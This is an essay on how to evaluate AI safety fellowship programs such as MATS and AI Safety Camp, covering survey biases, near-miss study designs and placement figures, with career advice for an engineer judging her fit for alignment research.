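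Several of these are probably true at once, and there is some evidence for selection. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30 percent of the former fellows who replied said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that in two recent cohorts, the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publication record contributed most to predicting whether they would publish after the program. Someone who had already published would probably have done so again without MATS.

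The only evidence about training and credentials is fellows' own opinions. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, fellows mentioned improved skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* concludes that fellows mostly credit connections and résumés rather than skills. Skills were the most common single answer, but the other three, all kinds of credential, got 75 mentions in total. The published list of answers does not include finding out whether the work suited them.

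The explanations are hard to separate using publication records. Judging by MATS's cohort labels, 134 of 179 fellows who took the extension in four recent cohorts later published something (75 percent), compared with 69 of 116 who left after the main program (59 percent). That gap could come from the extra months of research, from selection for the extension, or from fellows leaving early for jobs where they had less reason to publish.

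### Fellows who leave the field

A good fit test should lead some people to leave the field, but each person who leaves lowers the program's placement rate. In the invented admissions example earlier, 52 percent of those admitted suited the work. A perfect test would then lead 48 out of 100 fellows to leave, and a program that placed 80 would put at least 28 people into work that didn't suit them. The real share of suitable fellows may be much higher, so the 80 percent that MATS reports is not evidence of a bad test. But without knowing that share, we can't tell whether a placement rate is too low or too high.

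A fellow can also stay in the field for reasons that have little to do with fit. One person told MATS in 2024 that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the program, and that they were less than 70 percent sure the change was for the better. If they take a research job, they will count as a success even if they would have done better elsewhere.

### What the MATS surveys found

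The 2024 survey covered the first four MATS programs, which ran from the winter of 2021-22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, or 46 percent of those eligible. Of those who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. MATS combines these into a figure of 78 percent. Independent research can mean a well-funded project or a few months of living on savings while applying for jobs, so the 49 percent is closer to what most people would call a placement.

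The share of alumni doing alignment work could be much lower or higher than the survey found, depending on the people who didn't reply. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all, and 56 of them said they were doing alignment work. The true share would be 36 percent if none of the nonrespondents were doing it and 90 percent if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

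A few late replies can also change the figures for rarer outcomes considerably. One respondent, or 1.4 percent, reported working on making AI more capable. Two more alumni doing that kind of work replied after MATS had compiled the figures, and including them would have raised the share to 4.1 percent. MATS points out that this figure would be misleading too, because several other people had also replied late.

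When MATS asked respondents what difference the program had made, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Someone who saw only a one in ten chance that the program had made the difference could honestly answer "possibly", so we can't use this figure to work out how many publications MATS caused. Fourteen percent said the program had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10 percent said by more than six.

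In 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the organization was preparing an updated impact analysis, but MATS doesn't appear to have published it yet. The closest substitute is the unsigned collection's analysis of the 2025 survey, which received 123 replies. MATS recommends treating the results as an upper bound because of who tends to reply.

The employment figures in the MATS analysis need even more caution. In its table, about 95 percent of the 106 people with usable data work at an AI safety organization and about 81 percent at a leading AI company. If both figures are right, at least three-quarters of the group fall into both categories. Someone on a company's safety team might reasonably count in both, but the written summary gives 50 to 80 percent or more for safety organizations, so the analysis probably misclassified some employers.

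The 80 percent figure in recent recruitment material is hard to check because no method is given. MATS may have looked up where its alumni work, as it said in 2024 it was doing, which would avoid the problem of missing replies. Its call for applications for summer 2026 gives the same 80 percent for alumni in general, without the restriction to people who graduated before 2025. The restriction is sensible because many recent fellows are still in the extension, but a figure for earlier graduates may not hold for all alumni.

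### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

In 2024, the consultancy Arb Research tried to estimate how many people had joined the field only because of AI Safety Camp. It surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about 10 percent of the total. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth to sixth editions, which all ran online. This second part didn't depend on who answered the survey.

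Of the 101 people, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that grew out of it. Some of the 21 already had research experience in related fields and might well have published anyway. After excluding those with such experience, Arb judged that 8 people (7.9 percent of the 101) had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (17 percent) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the pivotal share would be 1.6 percent of all 249 participants. Arb considered the career records more reliable than the survey and put the share at 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. At the camp's proposed budgets, that is roughly $12,000 to $30,000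 for each new researcher.

The camp would look far more successful if Arb had reported only a placement rate. Among survey respondents, 17 of 24 (71 percent) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, and 48 of the 101 people tracked had published in AI or AI safety. If the camp did cause all 8 plausible career changes, it was responsible for about one in six of the people with publications.

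Even the count of 8 is partly guesswork, because Arb had no comparison group. Some people with no research experience would have started publishing without the camp, as students often do. But the method also misses anyone who moved into the field without publishing. With only 101 people, chance alone gives a range of about 4 to 15 percent, which is wider than Arb's own.

Arb's assessment also has conflicts of interest. The camp's organizers commissioned it, and Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, is a former participant whom it presents as a typical success. It also gives the number of respondents who called the camp pivotal as 4 in one place and 5 in another. Still, the organizers let Arb publish its lowest estimate along with the rest, and an assessment written to please them would probably have emphasized the 71 percent figure.

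Only one survey respondent had left AI safety. Arb suggests that future research should examine why some participants never moved into the field, and whether they lacked interest or failed to get funding. Those answers would be more useful for judging how well the camp tests fit than another estimate of how many people it recruited.

### Seventeen programs without a comparison group

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked at how 17 programs measure their results. The programs included MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs, ERA, PIBBSS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, as well as several courses and policy fellowships. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the program's own pages.

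| What programs publish | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats about method beside the main figure | 2 |

Programs' strongest figures appear mostly in their advertisements. LASR Labs says in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but it has published no report explaining the number. MATS publishes much more than most programs and reports lower figures along with their limitations, so readers who compare only percentages will tend to favor the programs that explain their figures least.

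The audit covers what programs publish, and some may have better evidence in private. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had done several detailed investigations of MATS that it never released. He also argued that the funder's staff might evaluate these programs better than outsiders because they understand the research. A member of the funder's team writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the funder's surveys and conversations suggest large and predictable effects from past programs. That may be right, but the funder is assessing its own grants, and surveys of people who stayed in the field can't show who would have stayed anyway.

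In response to the audit, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training and was not among the 17, published its own impact assessment. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group. ML4Good said it would aim to add one for its next cohort.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Applicants rejected just below the cutoff are the obvious comparison group. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which would compare them with applicants who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly the same on average, so if far more of the higher-scoring group end up in AI safety, the program probably caused the difference.

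Suppose a program scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. The share who work in AI safety 18 months later will rise with the score anyway, because stronger applicants find jobs more easily. Say it climbs smoothly to 42 percent just below 80, then jumps to 54 percent just above. The program's effect at the cutoff is the size of the jump, 12 percentage points. In general, with *Y* for the outcome, *s* for the score and *c* for the cutoff,

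$$\text{effect at the cutoff} = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] \;-\; \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s]$$

Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would give a much bigger difference, since it would also include the advantage that stronger applicants had from the start.

Programs already have applicants' scores. Thomas-Walters suggests using full-time work in AI safety after 18 months as the main outcome and publications as a secondary one, because both are mostly public and can be collected without a survey. But applicants gave their information for a selection decision, so a program would need fresh consent or a documented legal basis before using it for research.

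At MATS, each stream ranks applicants separately, which creates dozens of small cutoffs instead of one large one. Researchers could compare the last person each stream admitted with the first person it waitlisted. Using the central score instead would be simpler, but passing that cutoff only sends an applicant on to the mentors. Based on the summer 2026 figures, passing raises the chance of an offer by only about 13 percentage points, so a study would need about 60 times as many people to measure the program's effect that way.

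Near-miss applicants also try again. In summer 2026, about a quarter of MATS applicants had applied before, and some people MATS turns down will join LASR Labs or SPAR instead. If a third of the comparison group got the same benefit from a later fellowship, the study would measure only two-thirds of the true effect. It would also show only whether MATS is better than whatever near-miss applicants do next. In an older comment, Kidd described that alternative as applying for funding, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers emails. He added that many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient and couldn't find better options, which a near-miss study would test directly.

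### Replies and objections

Kidd's main reply to Thomas-Walters was that MATS exists to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so a fellow who would have entered the field anyway still counts as a success if she enters it sooner. That is a fair point about placement rates, but Thomas-Walters answered that it makes the study easier, because researchers can compare how long each group takes to find a first role.

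Kidd also objected to another proposal from the comments, that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Mentors are volunteers, and MATS can't make them work with people they didn't choose. Alumni who found an organization or take a leading role typically do so 6 to 18 months after the program, and Kidd expects AI to match people at most tasks within a few years, so he thinks each cohort is too valuable to use for an experiment. Thomas-Walters replied that a retrospective study would avoid these problems, because no mentor would have to take a different fellow and the people who applied in 2023 have already had three years to find work.

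A lottery would, however, help separate the effect of the fellowship from the effect of being selected. One commenter suggested drawing lots among applicants whom staff couldn't tell apart, and giving the losers a certificate showing that they had qualified. Employers would then know that both groups had passed the same selection. If the winners still did better, the difference would have to come from the fellowship itself, including its training and contacts.

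Another commenter worried that if one fellow in a cohort of 60 produces half of the cohort's impact, she was probably an obvious choice, so a study of people near the cutoff would leave her out. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to have found a job without the fellowship, so the program may make more difference to people near the cutoff.

A near-miss study measures a program's effect on jobs better than its impact. Suppose an outstanding researcher's next ten years are worth 100 and a borderline fellow's are worth 5. Getting the outstanding researcher started six months earlier adds about 5, while raising the borderline fellow's chance of entering the field by 20 points adds 1. The study would find a large effect on careers but miss most of the value, because it covers only borderline applicants. This matters less to the engineer, who would want to know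 what the program does for someone like her.

Small samples are a bigger practical problem. MATS waitlisted 63 people in summer 2026. If researchers compared them with the 63 people who had only just got in, and about half of each group ended up in AI safety, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{63}} \approx 0.25$$

or 25 percentage points. They would need about six cohorts of that size to detect 10 points, and a full discontinuity design, which also has to estimate how outcomes rise with the score, would need perhaps three times as many people again. LASR Labs, with 12 to 16 participants at a time, could never do it alone. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling several programs, though the result would then be an average and wouldn't show which of them worked. As another commenter pointed out, a small study that finds no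 clear effect hasn't shown that the program does nothing.

A program could also run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were favorable. To prevent this, it could publicly register its outcome definitions and methods beforehand, and have someone classify applicants' careers without knowing who was admitted.

### How winning can create later success

Near-miss studies in other fields show how much a single decision can change a career. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses review scores from a large Dutch grant program for recent PhD graduates to compare applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much research funding, a difference of about €180,000.

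Reviewers had rated the winners and the people who just missed a grant almost equally. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners did better in later competitions because of what they had achieved with the first grant, which suggests that winning was an advantage in itself. Part of the gap arose because those who had just missed a grant applied for other grants less often.

Fellowships could easily work the same way. The engineer might get the last place in a stream while an equally able applicant is first on the waitlist. Eight years later, the engineer might be a well-funded researcher, while the other applicant went back to software and never applied again. Anyone comparing them, perhaps even the other applicant, would conclude that the selectors had judged well.

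The same problem affects results within a fellowship, because mentors' opinions influence fellows' later funding and jobs. Suppose mentors rated fellows good or bad by tossing a coin, and a good rating raised a fellow's chance of a research job from 50 to 70 percent. The ratings would correlate with later employment at about 0.20, even though they contained no information about the fellows.

Researchers can sometimes separate the effects of a program's parts if it has two selection cutoffs. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) studied Start-Up Chile, which gave new companies money and office space, then selected some of them for business training. They found no evidence that the money and space helped by themselves, but companies that also got the training did better. A fellowship with an extension also selects twice, but MATS rejects so few extension applicants that researchers would need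 many cohorts to learn much.

### Why a program's effect is not its accuracy

Even a perfect near-miss study would measure how the program affects people near the cutoff, not how accurately it tests their fit. Suppose 100 such people are all rejected, and 50 of them go into alignment research anyway. Only 25 of those 50 suit the work, and another 25 who would have suited it go elsewhere. If the same 100 people instead got a fellowship that tested fit perfectly and did nothing else, the 50 who suit the work would enter the field and the other 50 wouldn't. This would move 50 people into better careers, but the study would find no effect because the placement rate is 50 percent in both cases.

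Conversely, a fellowship that gave everyone an impressive credential and identical praise would raise the placement rate without helping anyone choose. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to check whether fellows who did better in the program than the others also did better later.

### Studying the test itself

A study of whether a fellowship works as a test of fit would ask each fellow beforehand how likely she is to want to do alignment research in three years. At the end of the fellowship she would answer again, and her mentor and a second judge would each rate her prospects. The second judge's rating would stay sealed so that it couldn't affect her career. Three years later, reviewers who hadn't seen any of these answers or ratings would assess her recent work, and she would say whether she wanted to continue it. The fellowship is a useful test to the extent that the judgments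 made at the end predict these outcomes better than the information available at the start.

MATS could try a rough version now. It has mentor ratings for about 370 fellows from four cohorts and a record of what many of them have published since. If the ratings predicted publications no better than the applications did, that would be some evidence against the fellowship as a test of fit. If the ratings predicted publications better, the reason might still be that mentors helped the fellows they rated highly get funding or jobs, and only the sealed rating could rule that out.

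Fellows who do badly and leave would be the hardest to learn about. They produce no alignment research to assess, so nobody finds out how many of them would have been good at it. Correlations among admitted fellows have a similar gap, because they leave out rejected applicants. Programs could offer a second, paid placement with a different mentor to a random sample of fellows with poor results. If 20 people accepted and 8 did well, an estimated 40 percent of poor results would be misleading, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 61 percent. That range is wide, but this would be the first direct evidence of how often people who do badly in a fellowship can do well with another mentor.

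Researchers could also follow near-miss applicants for longer. If fellowships test fit well, people who enter the field after one should be less likely to leave within a few years than near-miss applicants who entered without one, because the fellowship will already have put off those who dislike the work. But a fellowship is also a credential, which could keep people in the field by making it easier to find the next job. The study would therefore have to ask everyone who stayed whether they would choose the same work again, and everyone who left whether they had wanted to leave.

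## How should someone act on a good, bad or missing result?

Nobody has run such a study, so the engineer will have to interpret her result without knowing how often the test is wrong. She can still make a rough estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that she starts with a 30 percent chance of being suited to a research direction, and that mentors give a strong verdict to 80 percent of fellows who are suited to their direction and 40 percent of those who aren't. Among 100 fellows like her, 24 would be suited and get a strong verdict, while 28 would get one without being suited. A strong verdict therefore raises her chance to 46 percent (24 / 52), and a weak one lowers it to 12.5 percent (6 / 48).

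She can put in her own figures more easily by using odds:

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of well-suited fellows who get this result}}{\text{share of other fellows who get it}}$$

Here a strong verdict doubles her odds and a weak one divides them by three.

Now suppose the mentor scoped the project badly, so that only 60 percent of well-suited fellows get a strong verdict. A strong verdict would then raise her chance of being well suited to 39 percent, and a weak one would lower it only to 22 percent. She has less reason to think a weak verdict reflects her own fit, because 12 of the 30 well-suited fellows now get one instead of six. The example assumes that bad scoping doesn't affect the other fellows. If it cut their share of strong verdicts from 40 to 25 percent, a strong verdict would raise her chance to 51 percent and a weak one would lower it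 to 19 percent.

Given the career values invented at the start, she should switch to alignment research if there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that she is suited to it. The table adds a second, well-scoped placement in the same research direction with a different mentor.

| First placement | Chance afterwards | If the second verdict is strong | If the second verdict is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
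| Strong verdict, good project | 46% | 63% | 22% |
| Strong verdict, bad project | 39% | 56% | 18% |
| Weak verdict, bad project | 22% | 36% | 9% |
| Weak verdict, good project | 12.5% | 22% | 5% |

Another placement could still change her decision after a strong verdict, but not after a weak verdict on a good project, because even a strong second verdict would leave her chance well below the 37.5 percent threshold. In that case she would do better to try another direction, where one strong verdict would justify switching if she starts with a chance of at least 23 percent. After a weak verdict on a bad project, a strong second verdict would raise her chance to 36 percent, close enough to the threshold that she could reasonably decide based on how much she enjoys the work.

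### What to settle before starting

The engineer should first decide what she wants to learn about her fit. Lynette Bye's *How to make career decisions and have impact* describes how Bye tried to draft a blog post every day for a week to find out whether she could write fast enough to be a journalist. She didn't manage it, but she learned little about journalism because blogging is different. In hindsight, she would have taken the headline of a short published article, tried to write the piece in a day and compared her version with the original. Bye also recommends choosing tests whose results are hard to predict. For the engineer, that rules out a stream that mainly needs someone to write code.

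She should also write down what result would change her plan, because it gets harder to be honest about this later. *David Matolcsi's Shortform* describes how, eight months into his work on AI safety as a mathematician, two friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He thinks he should have quit then, but he stayed for another seven months. He blames cowardice, since he was bad at coding and knew of few other places where a mathematician could work on AI safety. Jay Bailey had a loose rule for leaving. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he says he would have given up if he couldn't get a job in the field and had twice failed to get funding.

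A rule like that is easier to follow when the person has somewhere else to go. 80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* suggests preparing a Plan B (a promising alternative) and a Plan Z (a fallback for when everything goes wrong, such as returning to an old job). Before she leaves, the engineer could ask her manager whether she can come back and how long that option would stay open.

Half a page of notes every Friday during the fellowship would be enough. Without notes, she will probably judge all twelve weeks by the last two. Besides recording who suggested each change of plan, she could note how many hours she worked and how often she put off starting. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda recommends spending at least an hour after each small project on what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently.

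### What to ask the mentor

At the end of the fellowship, the engineer should ask which parts of the project she did on her own and where it would have stopped without her mentor. She can check her answers against her notes.

She should then ask how she compares with earlier fellows. The mentor could describe three of them without identifying anyone: one who now leads her own research, one who does good work on a team when someone else sets the questions, and one who went back to her old career. He could then say which of them the engineer most resembles and what she would need to reach the next level. She could also ask how many of the last ten people he supervised he would choose over her if he were picking fellows again, because that is hard to answer with a compliment.

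Compliments are poor evidence. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a software developer who retrained in AI policy. Government officials and PhD students told the developer, in effect, "wow, you sound super-qualified", but none of the developer's job applications led to an interview. The engineer could therefore ask her mentor whether he would supervise her again, which would take up his time, or recommend her to a colleague who is hiring, which would put his reputation at risk. Nanda says that referees, especially in the United States, are expected to "basically lie", so the engineer should ask for a private assessment as well as a reference.

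A mentor's opinion is only one prediction, and 80,000 Hours suggests averaging five or more. It also suggests asking people with hiring experience which traits matter most and how one measures up. Besides her mentor, the engineer could ask her research manager, a teammate and two researchers who have read her write-up. Their opinions won't be fully independent if they have all heard her mentor praise her.

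### A strong result under a strong mentor

The engineer should expect to do somewhat less well elsewhere. 80,000 Hours cites a study of star investment analysts who tended to fall in the industry rankings after changing firms, which suggests that their old teams contributed to their success.

A good result nearly misled Bailey. In the first week of his sprint for Nanda's stream, his teammate did most of the work, then proposed that they finish separately. Bailey gave up within days, and the teammate got in. Bailey now thinks the split was the best thing that could have happened to him. If they had succeeded as a pair, he would probably have spent the next two months unproductive and miserable.

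The quickest next step is for the fellow to spend one or two weeks on a question she has chosen herself, and write up the answer before showing it to her mentor. If that goes well, a second project with a different mentor would give her more evidence than staying longer with the first. If she is about to join her mentor's team, she can skip both, because she will still have her mentor's help.

### A weak result under an absent mentor

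A fellow in this position shouldn't give up yet. Bailey got little done in his first fellowship, even though his mentor was closely involved. The projects weren't ready when the fellows arrived, and the mentor asked him not to publish the one quick result he had. Bailey also spent time on mathematics that he could have spent on engineering, his strength. He concludes that poor productivity is often due to the situation, especially when someone is having much more trouble than in past jobs. The engineer can compare the fellowship with four years of past work.

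She can start by asking an experienced researcher to spend an hour reading her weekly notes and say what they would have advised, and when. Her mentor's absence explains much of the project's failure if one remark in week two would have saved it, but much less if the researcher would have suggested the same things her mentor did and she ignored them. She could then do a part-time project through SPAR with a mentor who promises to meet every week. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made.

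### Skill without enjoyment, and enjoyment without results

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan describes feeling reasonably competent but not getting very far in six months of work. Tan mentions a lack of good mentorship, poor self-management and mediocre research taste, but thinks motivation was the biggest problem. Tan wanted to know what AI models believe and aim for, and didn't enjoy improving the methods for studying their internals. But Tan did enjoy finding weaknesses in other people's interpretability research, and had published a paper that did this. Tan then went to MATS to work under a different mentor, Owain Evans, whose experiments mostly study how language models behave.

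If the engineer does good work but doesn't enjoy it, she could look through her notes for the tasks she did without pushing herself, and spend a week doing only those. A second project in a research direction that involves more of these tasks would be a proper test. If she dislikes that project too, being good at the work isn't enough reason to do it for ten years.

A fellow who enjoys the work but gets no results is more likely to misread the outcome, because she wants to continue. Nanda warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction before they can recognize a bad one. The fellow could spend two weeks trying to reproduce a published result that her mentor considers manageable. If she can't reproduce it, her trouble is with execution, and she may need more practice. If she can, she probably has more trouble choosing questions, and could work with someone who chooses them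 for her. Bailey found a role like this in his interpretability project. His collaborator, Joseph Bloom, did almost all the analysis, while Bailey took on engineering tasks that Bloom had been putting off.

She also needs a stopping date. Without one, she could spend months on a project that should have ended with AI Safety Camp, as the developer in *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* did. Nanda recommends working in one- or two-week sprints and changing projects after each one unless the work looks truly promising.

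### Rejection everywhere

If every program rejects an applicant, her fit for the work has hardly been tested, so the rejections barely lower the probability that she suits it. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes someone who applied for autumn 2026 with no machine learning experience on their résumé. Astra and OpenAI's fellowship had already rejected them, and eight of the nine MATS streams they applied to also rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them.

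Rejected applicants seldom find out why. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* criticizes rejection emails for placating people while hiding the reason, and suggests that fellowships write letters recommending promising candidates to one another. Without a stated reason, applicants can learn more from how they felt about the application tasks. *Python & Fellowship Tests* describes one person's applications to about half a dozen programs. The applicant mostly disliked writing essays about papers, took this as a sign that pure research might not suit them, and stopped applying so they could spend the time on projects. That was sensible, though an application essay tests only a small part of research.

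Someone with no result could most easily get evidence of fit from a few days of research. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists a three-day online hackathon from the research organization Apart and a 30-hour project sprint from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. It estimates that people who apply to three to five SPAR projects have about a 20 percent chance of getting in.

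### What the testing costs

The successful MATS applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the application, including 20 to 25 writing about 4,500 words for the nine streams. They think someone similar could finish in about 24 hours by applying to fewer streams. MATS says most people complete the first stage in one or two hours, so applicants rejected then lose little time. Another applicant logged about 60 hours applying to seven programs and got three offers. They spent 22 of those hours on MATS, which rejected them, and three and a half on ERA, which made them an offer.

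Suppose every MATS applicant spends 2 hours on the first form, those who reach the mentors spend 16 more on tests and essays, and those on a stream's list spend another 6 on interviews. Based on the summer 2026 admission figures, applicants would together spend about 150 hours for each offer, more than AI Safety Camp requires of a team member.

*Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*, a post by a fellowship program, offers a calculator for deciding whether to apply. It works roughly like this:

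$$\text{value} = P(\text{offer}) \times (\text{stipend} + \text{other benefits} - \text{income given up}) - \text{cost of applying}$$

The program also adds £10 for what the applicant learns. In one example, a professional has a 10 percent chance of getting in. The fellowship would pay her a £7,500 stipend and bring other benefits she values at £10,000, but she would give up £16,000 in income. If she values her time at £60 an hour, she loses £20 on average by spending three hours on the application and gains £40 by spending two. An applicant objected that many people would otherwise spend the time on another application, not on leisure, and that rejections are demoralizing and usually come without feedback. The program replied that people should think harder about what they would otherwise do during the fellowship, which takes over a hundred times as many hours as applying.

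Lost income is usually the largest cost for someone with a good job. If the engineer earns $150,000 a year, twelve weeks of unpaid leave would cost her about $35,000 before tax. MATS's $15,000 stipend would cover less than half of that, though she would also get housing and meals. Moving at short notice can also be expensive. The successful MATS applicant had a few days to accept and rushed to cancel housing in Pittsburgh and drop out of a master's program at Carnegie Mellon.

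Drifting from one fellowship to the next can set someone back more than any single fellowship. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, 72 went on to another fellowship. That may be a reasonable way to change careers, but each new fellowship delays the decision. According to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, the median move into AI safety takes a year or more. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026, so competition for jobs afterwards could be severe. A year after a government placement ended, the developer who retrained in AI policy reached "a personal breaking point" and gave up. If the engineer would take a third fellowship however the second went, she is no longer testing her fit and should start looking for a job.

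### Starting without a place

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* argues that people whom programs keep rejecting should stop waiting for permission. Its writer spent about seven months mainly on applications and came to feel they were practicing looking competent instead of becoming competent. The writer advises choosing a risk and one to three promising ways to reduce it, finding people who already work on them, and offering those people specific help for free. A contributor to the post says they would rather collaborate with someone who has spent a few months trying to build useful things, even failed ones, than with someone who has spent that time on applications.

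Working alone is also a different test of fit. Suppose 40 percent of well-suited people and 10 percent of others get a good result without a mentor. If the engineer again starts with a 30 percent chance of being well suited, success would raise that chance to 63 percent, compared with 46 percent after a strong verdict in a fellowship. Failure would lower it only to 22 percent. She would learn a lot about whether she can direct herself, but she would probably fail and not know why.

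She would also lose the person most likely to tell her that an idea is hopeless. Nanda thinks that pressing fellows to change direction is one of the most valuable things he does for them. He thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because experiments take few resources and give quick feedback, and he suggests spending two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each. Someone working alone on theory could be wrong for months without noticing. Policy work is even harder to start alone. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* points out that policy work depends on contacts and credentials, and that a beginner can do harm.

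The advice is meant for people who can motivate themselves and have enough savings. One commenter recommends having enough money to last at least six months, and preferably a year, longer than planned, and advises against doing this as a first job. Others warn that people with children, student loans or no family support shouldn't let anyone pressure them into quitting. *I'm leaving AI alignment* names funding as the main requirement for independent research because everything else depends on it. A paid fellowship is therefore safer than working alone full time for someone with few savings and no dependents, but a parent with a mortgage may not be able to afford either.

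Many people in that position can still find a few hours a week. Commenters suggest four to eight hours alongside a job. One commenter who cannot afford to quit has led an AI Safety Camp project part time while continuing to apply for suitable roles. The engineer could spend six hours a week for two months on small interpretability projects, about 50 hours in total, without asking her employer for anything. If she still wanted to do the work in the eighth week, she could apply to SPAR with a short write-up of what she had found, and wait to decide whether to quit until a mentor had seen her work.
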